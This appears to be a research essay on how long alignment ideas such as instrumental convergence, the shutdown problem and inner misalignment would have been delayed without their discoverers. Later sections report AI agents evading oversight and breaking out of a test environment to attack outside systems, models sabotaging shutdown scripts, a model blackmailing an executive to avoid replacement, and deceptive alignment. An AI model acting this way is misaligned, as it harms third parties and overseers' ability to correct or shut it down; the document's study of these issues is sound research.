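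Wars and closed borders have separated whole scientific communities. These separations give each side time in which it could find the other's results independently, but they also lead the two sides to work on different things, as happened during the First World War and the Cold War. If one side never finds what the other found, its scientists may have tried and failed, or they may never have asked the question. Alignment has a weaker separation, between academics who do not read the Alignment Forum and the people who write for it. Ideas still pass between the two groups in conversation, so each supposed rediscovery needs to be checked for contact.

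Lost or unpublished work helps in the same way. Galois died in 1832, and his main manuscript on the theory of equations was not published until 1846. Other mathematicians did related work on permutations in those years, but none is known to have reproduced the theory in full. If we treat this as fourteen years in which others could have rediscovered the theory but didn't, the rediscovery rate was probably below about 0.2 a year, so the mean delay was probably more than five years.

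The sudden death of a leading scientist provides a different kind of evidence, since its timing is unrelated to how close the scientist's problems were to being solved. One can compare topics that lost a leader with similar topics that did not, and see whether progress slowed. But this measures the general pace of a topic, whereas a counterfactual delay concerns a particular result, and nobody knows which results the scientist would have produced. Leaders also review papers, supervise students and influence which approaches get funded, so a death can affect progress through more than the loss of the leader's own research. A field might speed up after a death because newcomers can try other approaches, but this would not mean that the leader's own results were easy to replace. Alignment has also had too few leaders and too short a history for this method.

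### Models trained only on earlier text

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training a language model on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. To estimate delays, one would ideally train a series of models with cutoffs a year apart and have each attempt the same problem thousands of times. If a result began to appear often at cutoffs well before its discovery, that would suggest that anyone who asked the right question could have found it by then.

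Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much cheaper, but it does not reliably remove the later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. Hiding later papers from the model is not enough either. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) controls which documents a model can retrieve, but treats what the model learned in training as "a declared, audited threat rather than a solved problem".

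*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms to try to get round this. In a small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an open-weight OpenAI model had to say which of two candidates was the real reinterpretation in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names changed, where guessing would give 50%, so it seems to have been recalling the answers. In the Lorentz and Einstein case, however, it scored 100% even with the names changed. Perhaps it recognised the story anyway, in which case removing the terminology doesn't guarantee a fair test.

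Asking current models when a result would have appeared is no better. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific events after their training ended, and their forecasts fell short most on questions of timing. Predictions about the content of later work are hard to score, because a vague forecast can match many later papers. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 624 trials in which they gave models a field's literature up to a cutoff and compared up to five proposed ideas with later papers. Qwen2.5, an older model, beat GPT-4.1 and also made broader forecasts, but the experiment could not show how much the breadth helped.

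Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. The paper proposes testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the machines Alan Turing described in 1936. But talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because the filters missed some later text.

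Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced one way that later text gets into a historical model's training data. Library records may date a journal by the year of its first issue, so a volume printed decades later can be mistaken for an old one. Their model, which has a cutoff of 1913, learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. When they asked several historical models about events after the cutoff, at most 0.9% of the answers showed any knowledge, even under lenient marking. But under strict marking, the best version of their own model recalled only 6.2% of the events it should have known about, and talkie recalled 34.5%, so these models could contain a good deal of later knowledge that the questions didn't reveal.

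The same weakness makes failures hard to interpret. Scans of old books often contain errors, and Levine and colleagues found that training on uncorrected scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Given examples of computer programs, their models could write only one-line programs or small variations on the examples. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. It once suggested, when told about the photoelectric effect, that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it imitated the language of old physics without following the reasoning. Hla had also given it the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, and success after such a hint would be weak evidence of how soon someone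 else would have thought of the experiment.

Model-based estimates would exaggerate the delays of concepts in particular if language models could not make the step that makes a result conceptual. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that they are structurally incapable of the leap from experience to new axioms, although they could plausibly deduce the consequences once someone supplied the axioms. "Incapable" looks too strong, because in May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, considers this a genuine conceptual advance that introduced some new abstractions on a small scale. Historical models are far weaker than the systems that do such work, and for now their failures probably reflect poor data and small size more than the difficulty of the ideas.

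For alignment, the relevant cutoffs lie in this century, when text is less scarce. Luo and colleagues mention families of models that other researchers built, mainly for work in finance, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. The largest of these models has 4 billion parameters, so it would probably be too weak to produce a new alignment concept. Even with a much better model, researchers would still need a way to convert a success rate per thousand attempts into years of delay. They would first have to test the models on results that different people are known to have reached independently, and see whether higher success rates went with shorter intervals between the discoveries.

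### Delay of the idea, of its uptake and of later work

Even if we knew exactly when someone else would have had an idea, we might not know how much difference the delay would have made. The counterfactual delay is how much later the idea would have appeared. Uptake delay is the time between the first statement of the idea and its use by the field. It is part of actual history, so anyone can look for it in the record. A third delay is how much later the work that built on the idea would have arrived.

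Suppose someone published an idea in an obscure essay in 2015 and the field began to use it in 2021. Without the essay, a well-known laboratory would have published it in 2019, and the field would have begun to use it two years later. The delay of the idea is four years, but the field starts using it in 2021 either way. In general, the date of first use changes by d + u′ − u, where d is the delay of the idea, u is the actual uptake delay and u′ is the uptake delay the rival's version would have had. The change can be negative if a badly explained first version discourages a rival who would have explained the idea well.

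Follow-on work often needs several ingredients and can't start until the last one arrives. If an idea arrives in 2016 but computers powerful enough to use it arrive in 2020, moving the idea to 2021 delays the application by one year instead of five. In a strict chain, where each step needs only the one before, the full delay carries over to every later step unless people find another route.

The counterfactual delay of an idea can be much longer than the delay of the work built on it. For example, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem in group theory in 1979, and mathematicians soon used it to apply the classification of the finite simple groups, a major result in algebra, to other problems. Most of the theorem had been in a book by Camille Jordan since 1870. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* quotes the mathematician Peter Cameron's suggestion that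 nobody pursued it because it "was not of much use" before the classification. If Jordan had never written the book, that part of the theorem would have arrived 109 years later, but the work built on it would have arrived at about the same time as it did.

The delay of an idea helps show whether concepts need rare insight, but someone deciding what research to fund has more reason to care about the delay of later work that builds on the idea. For Jordan's theorem, the delay of later work was close to zero.

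## How often discoveries are made twice in other sciences

Scientists have been noticing multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, for centuries. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, reports that he and Elinor Barber examined 264 in detail. He regarded multiples as normal and singletons, discoveries made only once, as the exceptions that need explaining. In the historian Brooke's summary of the argument, others would have made these discoveries too if the first discoverer had not forestalled them.

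One argument for this view was that scientists worry a great deal about priority. That shows they expect rivals, but they could be wrong about how close the rivals are. Henry Cavendish's unpublished work is better evidence. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death and that other scientists made them again. If Merton was right, the lack of a known rival for a result such as logical induction is weak evidence that the result would have come much later without its discoverers.

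Merton qualified his claim about inevitability. A list of multiples leaves out everyone who worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He wrote that if funders reduce the number far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

He also thought that some scientists contribute far more than others. Other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of people to make them all. If so, a scientist can be very hard to replace even though no single discovery of theirs would have come much later without them.

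Even discoverers may not know whether they made a discovery independently. The statistician Allen Wallis numbered the tables in his 1956 textbook by page, then learned that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Merton quotes a reply in which Wallis says he is almost certain the handbook is in his office. Wallis didn't recall looking in it, but thought he might have seen the numbering, forgotten it and later reinvented it.

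The 1963 paper gives the share of multiples that led to priority disputes, which fell from 92% before 1700 to 33% in the first half of the twentieth century. It doesn't give the intervals between co-discoverers, which would be more useful for estimating delays. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* has dates for a few cases, from which one can calculate the gaps:

| Result | First statement | Later discovery | Gap, calculated from the dates |
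|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of van der Waerden's 1926 conjecture on permanents | Egorychev, around 1980 | Falikman, around 1980 | About zero |
| The maximum flow through a network equals its smallest bottleneck | Ford and Fulkerson, 1954 | Kotzig, 1956, in a restricted version | 2 years |
| The Clausen–von Staudt theorem on Bernoulli numbers | Clausen and von Staudt, 1840 | Ramanujan, 1911, without proof | 71 years |
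| The Pappus–Guldin theorems on surfaces and volumes of revolution | Pappus, around 300 | Guldin, early seventeenth century | About 1,300 years |

The paper's cases were chosen because they are interesting, so they can't show how common gaps of each length are. Since publication deters most rivals, recorded gaps are likely to be either very short or, where people had forgotten the first version, very long. Delays of five or ten years could be common and still rarely appear in the record.

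### How often rivals get there first

A collection of multiples also cannot show how common multiples are, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once. New Things Under the Sun reviews several attempts to count multiples within a whole population of research.

The oldest survey is Hagstrom's, of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in spring 1966. Of those who responded, 63% said someone else had published their result first at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%. As a rough check, a scientist with that risk would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of being beaten at least once. That is a lot for people in mid-career, so the true risk may have been somewhat higher.

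Hill and Stein had better data, from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their finished models in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same or a closely related protein, even if one was beaten to publication. They found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Teams that gave up before finishing a model would still be missing from the data.

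Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Of 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. New Things Under the Sun calls this figure too high, because the same author may have written both papers, and offers a guess of 2% to 3%. A shared word is also weak evidence that two papers made the same discovery, since they can borrow a term from another field and use it quite differently.

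A count based on patent disputes is far lower. American patent law used to favour the first person to invent something over the first to apply, so the patent office had to decide between rival claims. It issued 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014. Over a comparable period, inventors filed about 6.3 million applications that led to patents, so only about 0.02% faced a rival of this kind. Inventions may have fewer rivals than scientific papers do, but a formal legal contest is also a very demanding test of whether two people had the same idea.

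The earlier figure of a 54% to 67% chance of no rediscovery within twenty years is calculated from this range of 2% to 3% a year. The calculation assumes that every idea is equally likely to be rediscovered, which is almost certainly wrong. Suppose instead that 5% of ideas have a 30% yearly chance of rediscovery and the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still about 2.5%, but within twenty years nearly all the ideas in the first group would be rediscovered, while 82% of the others would not. Overall, 78% of ideas would have no rediscovery, compared with 61% if they all had the average rate.

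### Importance that people can see in advance

The protein data support a split like this. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only facts known before work on it began, such as how many earlier papers discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More groups worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular cluster of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer also averaged 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

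New Things Under the Sun concludes that the main results of science have a good deal of redundancy and the details have little, so its arithmetic also includes a yearly rate of 10% for important ideas. But redundancy protects an idea only if people recognise its importance beforehand. The review suggests that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were trying to make them.

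That exception could include many alignment concepts, since few researchers used to think that the behaviour of very capable AI systems was worth studying. If so, the evidence from other sciences would lead us to expect longer delays for concepts, even if finding them took no rare insight.

### Chance, long tails and inevitability

One way to study discoveries that nobody made is to look at how many multiples had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts an average of μ independent discoverers, who succeed by chance. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k is:

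P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

If μ is 1, 37% of the possible discoveries are made by nobody, 37% by one person, 18% by two people and 6% by three. The ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, so a researcher can estimate μ from multiples alone and then work out how many possible discoveries nobody made.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton summarises his studies of this kind. In 1978 he found that a Poisson model, which he credits to Price, accounts for nearly all the variation in the data of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He inferred that many possible discoveries are never made, and that scientific progress is to a large extent indeterminate. In 1979 he compared explanations based on chance, genius and the spirit of the age, using 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the age.

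Li and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from their groups of papers that had displaced the same predecessor. They selected papers with at least 100 citations and a high score on the disruption index, which compares three groups of later papers:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. If 70 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 40 cite only the references, D is (70 − 10)/120, or 0.5. Li and colleagues required D to be above 0.2, and treated each paper's most-cited reference as the predecessor that the paper had displaced.

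The number of such papers per predecessor had a long tail, with a few predecessors having many more than expected under a Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues also report long tails in Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's later collection of 1,434, and 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. This seems to contradict Simonton's finding for Merton's data. The disagreement may be mostly about the rare cases with many discoverers, since a Poisson curve could fit the far more common doubles and triples but not these cases.

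We would expect a long tail if each discovery's rivals arrived by chance but some discoveries attracted many more people than others, as the proteins did. The tail therefore doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The sample also includes only breakthroughs that happened, so we can't tell from it how many possible ones never did.

The larger problem is that these groups of papers may not be multiples. Li and colleagues sorted papers into 292 fields to show that a disruptive paper addresses the same problem as its predecessor. The two shared a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. But these fields are as broad as molecular biology, so papers in the same field may address different problems, and 38% of the pairs were in different fields.

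The paper's own examples show how much the matches vary. Watson and Crick's double helix and a paper by Franklin and Gosling both displaced an incorrect three-stranded model of DNA and are close to a strict match. They are a weaker example of independence, since Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on how simple equations can produce unpredictable behaviour displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection currents. Another paper could have displaced Rayleigh's by explaining convection better without containing any of the ideas that made Lorenz famous.

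So the study is decent evidence that several papers often supersede the same earlier work. It is much weaker evidence that someone else would have made a particular discovery, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect when breakthroughs happen.

### Science divided by war

New Things Under the Sun describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of science during the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

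Iaria and his co-authors then compared each paper's title with the five most similar titles from each side of the war. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. During the war, the similarity between papers from opposing sides fell every year. It stopped falling once journals circulated again, but did not fully recover.

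Titles show what people worked on rather than what they discovered, so they are only indirect evidence about rediscovery. They do suggest that communication can cause duplicate discoveries as well as prevent them, because reading the same journals leads people to the same problems.

The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, described in the same review, studied how the collapse of the Soviet Union affected American mathematicians. Andrei Kolmogorov had built up a school in Moscow from the 1930s, with students such as Vladimir Arnold. Americans did far less work in its subfields than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

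Some important results did appear in both the Soviet Union and the West. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that one problem in logic is at least as hard as every other problem in a large class called NP. Leonid Levin found a roughly equivalent result in Moscow at about the same time. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* adds that Jack Edmonds, then working about seventy miles from Cook, would or could have discovered it too. Kolmogorov's approach to complexity was also found twice, first by Ray Solomonoff in the United States in the early 1960s.

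These cases can't show how often rediscovery happened, because people remember both surprising gaps and surprising coincidences. If the 2% to 3% rates applied and the two sides had been completely isolated, Americans would not have known most of the ideas discovered in the Soviet Union. Yet when Soviet mathematics became available, the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. New Things Under the Sun suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that both sides may have found them. It proposes counting how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that did not reach the West had American counterparts. That would be one of the best available tests of how long rediscovery takes, especially if it also recorded the dates.

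### Whether theory differs from method

No published data set appears to give the intervals between co-discoverers separately for theoretical and experimental results. The closest data are in the supplement to Li and colleagues' paper, which reports a shorter "waiting time" for innovations in theory than for those in method. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what people claim about alignment.

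The waiting times in the supplement probably have little bearing on counterfactual delays. The supplement doesn't define the term, but it seems to mean the time between a breakthrough and the predecessor it displaced. For example, John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games came seven years after the book on game theory it displaced, and the 1983 paper that introduced simulated annealing, an optimisation method, came thirty years after its predecessor. Such gaps may show how quickly people build on earlier work, but they don't show how long a second discoverer would have taken.

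The classification is also doubtful. Li and colleagues gave a language model the titles and abstracts of each paper and its predecessor and asked whether the newer paper innovated in theory or in method. Their instructions counted a mathematical formalisation as a method, so formal theory of the kind found in alignment could be misclassified as method. They use Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks as an example of a method innovation, yet the model gave it a 63% chance of being theory.

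Theoretical results can have several discoverers at once. In the late 1920s Kazimierz Kuratowski characterised the networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing. Orrin Frink and Paul Smith found the same theorem in the United States, and according to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Lev Pontryagin in Moscow and Karl Menger in Vienna also knew it. Multiple discovery is presumably less likely when an experiment needs a rare instrument, just as it is when a proof needs methods few people can use.

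It may be more useful to distinguish discoveries by whether the question was already public. Anyone in structural biology can find out which protein structures are missing, and the van der Waerden conjecture had been in print for over fifty years when two people proved it. Many alignment concepts consist largely of a question that few people had thought to ask, and the counts from other sciences hardly cover such discoveries. Cook and Levin's result is one of the closer comparisons, because much of its importance lay in the idea of comparing the difficulty of a whole class of problems. They had that idea at about the same time, but both belonged to research communities that had been studying algorithms and complexity for years.

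## Delays for problem framings and threat models

Alignment concepts tend to have earlier versions, often in a novel or a passing remark. All four problem framings and threat models in the sample do, and the people who wrote the later versions had often read or worked with the people who wrote the earlier ones. Estimates of their delays are therefore rough judgements. No source gives the ranges below, which are based on publication dates and signs of contact between the writers.

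### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, that even a robot that only plays chess could be dangerous. If the robot chooses its actions by how much chess they lead to, it has reason to stop people from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has reason to acquire energy, matter and computing power, which would let it play more games, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom this harms. It has reason to protect the goal too, because a future version with a different goal might not play chess at all. The argument barely depends on chess, and the general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with a wide range of goals have reason to take some of the same steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

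Omohundro supported this with a theorem from economics. If an agent's preferences do not fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, the agent can lose resources for nothing. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. A system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove such inconsistencies, and he concluded that almost every sufficiently powerful system would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. Omohundro (2007) put the argument online in *The Basic AI Drives* on 30 November 2007, though people usually date it to 2008.

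The central claim was more than six years old by then. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, under the heading "Convergent Subgoals", that some subgoals serve many different final goals and so "will pop up even if not designed". He reasoned that an agent can usually achieve more if the future contains an effective agent with the same goal. Its own survival is a simple way to ensure this, although a different agent with the same goal would do just as well. The subgoals he wanted designers to avoid included preserving the current goal and turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware. He also noted that an agent gains nothing by surviving after it has achieved a goal that no later event can undo, and that an agent whose goal is to end its own existence will not try to survive.

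This is close to a strict match because it includes the general claim and Omohundro's main examples, though it lacks his argument from economics. Yudkowsky also drew a milder conclusion. He thought convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem" because they could not override a well-designed goal, and he used them mainly to predict what an AI would do if its design failed. Omohundro expected them in advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them. A researcher who needed the warning would have got it more clearly from Omohundro.

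Omohundro may not have reached the idea independently. In September 2007 he spoke at the annual summit of the Singularity Institute, the organisation that had published Yudkowsky's document and later became MIRI. He also thanked Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, for comments that led to additions to the paper, and credited him with one of three exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. Omohundro therefore had chances to hear about Yudkowsky's document, though none of this shows that he had read it.

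The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he credits Omohundro with two pioneering papers and acknowledges that the underlying idea is the same, so this is not a rediscovery. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. His example was that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do it. He also added some detail, arguing that for software that can copy itself, keeping the same goal is more fundamental than the survival of any particular copy. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point in 2001, and Bostrom cites other works by Yudkowsky, so even this detail may not be independent.

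Earlier remarks match instrumental convergence more loosely. A standard AI textbook reported in 2003 that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had once imagined an AI that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, lists Minsky only as a possible source. The story was circulating by 2001, when Yudkowsky discussed a version of it as one of the failures people asked about most often. But it involves only one goal, and to get from it to instrumental convergence, someone has to notice that the same thing would happen with most other goals.

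Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead self-improving programs to put their goals ahead of ours. This is a threat model, but it does not include the claim that different goals lead to the same steps. The online text is a considerably revised version, so some of its wording may date from after 1984.

Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* is perhaps closer. In it, a program spreads through computer networks, tries to preserve itself and acquire resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes the novel in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk and describes its plot using Bostrom's term for instrumental goals. The match probably looks closer in hindsight, since a reader in 1977 could easily have taken the book for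 a story about one program trying to survive.

Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, concluded from his timeline that such ideas were not sudden inventions of "a Few Great Men", but changed gradually as people passed them on over decades. An idea developed this way may still have depended on every person involved. When a reader asked how the history was useful, Muehlhauser replied that it could help predict how often people independently reach conclusions about AI risk. The timeline is weak evidence of this because it records who wrote an idea down, but seldom what they had read.

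The record also has large gaps. Muehlhauser's timeline ends in 1993, and he notes that the early archive of the extropians mailing list, where Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others first discussed many of these ideas, was kept private. Drexler (2018) recalls in his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* that he discussed AI safety around 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, but he did so only shortly before the talk, after what he called "decades of procrastination". He does not say whether the ideas included anything like instrumental convergence, but if someone in his position could wait that long, other people may have had the idea and never recorded it.

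If Omohundro's work was independent, then without Yudkowsky the general claim would have arrived at most six and a half years later. But a single gap is weak statistical evidence. Assuming a constant rediscovery rate and full exposure throughout those years, the estimated mean delay is 6.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 years to more than 250. The history of the people involved is more informative. By 2003 Bostrom had published the example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and anyone who compared this with the Riemann story would have had most of the general claim. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom discussed these subjects on the same mailing list, and few other people were working on them. A delay of 2 to 8 years seems reasonable.

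Yudkowsky had already published the central idea in Omohundro's work, so its estimated delay without Omohundro is zero. The full argument from economic rationality might have taken another 1 to 5 years, since Shulman was commenting on it by early 2008 and published his own paper about it in 2010.

AI agents have since behaved much as the idea predicts. OpenAI unintentionally tested its models on tasks they could not solve legitimately. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, investigated the incident in August 2026. More than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds had broken out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents often acted for broad, opportunistic reasons. For example, they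 worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group.

These agents all had similar tasks, so the incident is better evidence that agents seek generally useful means than that agents with different goals converge on the same means. Their training text also included many stories about machines behaving this way.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is how to remove a capable agent's reason to avoid shutdown without giving it a reason to cause shutdown. Suppose an agent expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps running and none if someone presses its off button. It has reason to keep people away from the button. If its designers make shutdown worth 150 paperclips to the agent, it has reason to press the button itself, or to behave so alarmingly that someone else does.

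Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set it out in *Corrigibility*, which MIRI released in October 2014 and presented at a workshop in 2015. They examined an earlier proposal of Armstrong's, utility indifference, which makes the agent value both outcomes equally. Let U_N be the agent's utility in normal operation and U_S its utility if someone presses the button. The designers add a correction θ to U_S:

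θ = E[U_N | button not pressed] − E[U_S | button pressed]

In the paperclip example θ is 100 − 0 = 100, so the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working, or to build one into new agents it creates. Soares and his co-authors concluded that the problem was still open.

The worry about switching machines off is much older. In a 1951 broadcast, Alan Turing mentioned that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good argued that switching a machine off would not be so simple. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good imagines a machine that recommends its own operators, has them paid well, chooses older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and eventually replaces them with robots. He concluded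 that people should watch the machine's motivation. This loosely matches half of the shutdown problem, because the machine avoids being switched off by manipulating people. The passage does not cover which goals would give an agent no reason to do this, or the risk of rewarding shutdown too much.

In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which treats the problem as one about learning. Suppose a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors, but people interrupt it whenever it goes out in the rain. It may learn that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors, which nobody wanted. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available next, so interruptions need not distort what it learns in the long run.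 Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually took, including any that people forced on it, so it has to be modified to avoid the distortion.

*The Off-Switch Game*, released in November 2016 by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models a robot that does not know how much a person values an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason weakens if the person makes mistakes and disappears if the robot is certain what the person wants.

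Armstrong co-wrote two of the three papers, so their appearance within just over two years is not clear evidence of independent discovery. *The Off-Switch Game* is a better candidate because it has different authors and a different solution, but it cites *Corrigibility* and could have taken the question from it. The interval of about two years is therefore weak evidence of how long the question would have been delayed without *Corrigibility*.

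Other facts also suggest a fairly short delay. By 2014 Omohundro's warning was well known among people who worried about AI, and once someone accepts that an agent may resist shutdown, an obvious next question is how to build one that won't. Russell's group had also begun to study robots that learn what people want, which led naturally to the group's own solution. Without *Corrigibility*, a clear statement of the design problem would probably have appeared 1 to 5 years later. The upper end allows for the possibility that everyone else became interested in the question because of Armstrong and the MIRI researchers.

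Experiments in 2025 found that language models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models saw a conflict between the instructions to allow shutdown and to finish the problems. When they told the models that shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later reported that several newer models still sometimes interfered when explicitly told not to.

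So these results are poor evidence that the models value their own survival, but instrumental convergence doesn't require them to. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is behaving much like Omohundro's chess robot.

In 2025, Anthropic tested something closer to Good's worry. Models handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

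### Inner misalignment

The shutdown problem is about which goal designers should give an agent, while inner misalignment is the possibility that training gives it some other goal. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on the training examples, and several goals may produce the same behaviour on those examples. In work first released in 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this by training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles well, but it had learned to go right when it was meant to learn to get the coin.

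*Risks from Learned Optimization*, released in June 2019 by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, is the standard account of the problem. It uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and it distinguishes that goal from the one the training process rewards. It also discusses which kinds of task and training make mesa-optimizers more likely. Its most worrying case is deceptive alignment, where the model behaves well in training so that training will not change its goal. This applies Omohundro's point that agents have reason to protect their goals.

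Several people had described parts of the problem earlier. By 2016 Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped create, had described "optimization daemons". The worry was that a powerful search might produce something that itself optimises for a different goal, as natural selection produced people who use contraception. Christiano had also written about learned systems with unintended goals. His *What failure looks like*, published less than three months before the 2019 paper, argued that training might favour systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is a good way to score well. *Embedded Agency* discussed a similar problem in its first online version in late 2018. Garrabrant co-wrote both it and the 2019 paper, so they can't count as independent discoveries.

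At least one participant in online discussions of AI alignment thinks that "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) probably contained little insight that had not existed before 2015, but made something central about alignment clear to many people who had missed it. The 2015 date is hard to check because most of the direct written precursors are from 2016 or later. The broader judgement seems right about the paper's central idea, that a trained system may optimise for the wrong thing. Without the paper, that idea would have arrived no later than it did.

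The delay for the full account in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is harder to estimate. The earlier informal worry about daemons lacked the paper's vocabulary and its analysis of when deception would benefit a model. Christiano and the MIRI researchers were close to writing something similar, so a delay of 1 to 3 years seems plausible. The uptake delay, the time before the field uses an idea, could have been longer. If the paper's main contribution was clarity, many researchers could have gone without the idea for more than 3 years had the paper not existed, even though anyone could have found it on Arbital. There is no good way to estimate the length of this uptake delay.

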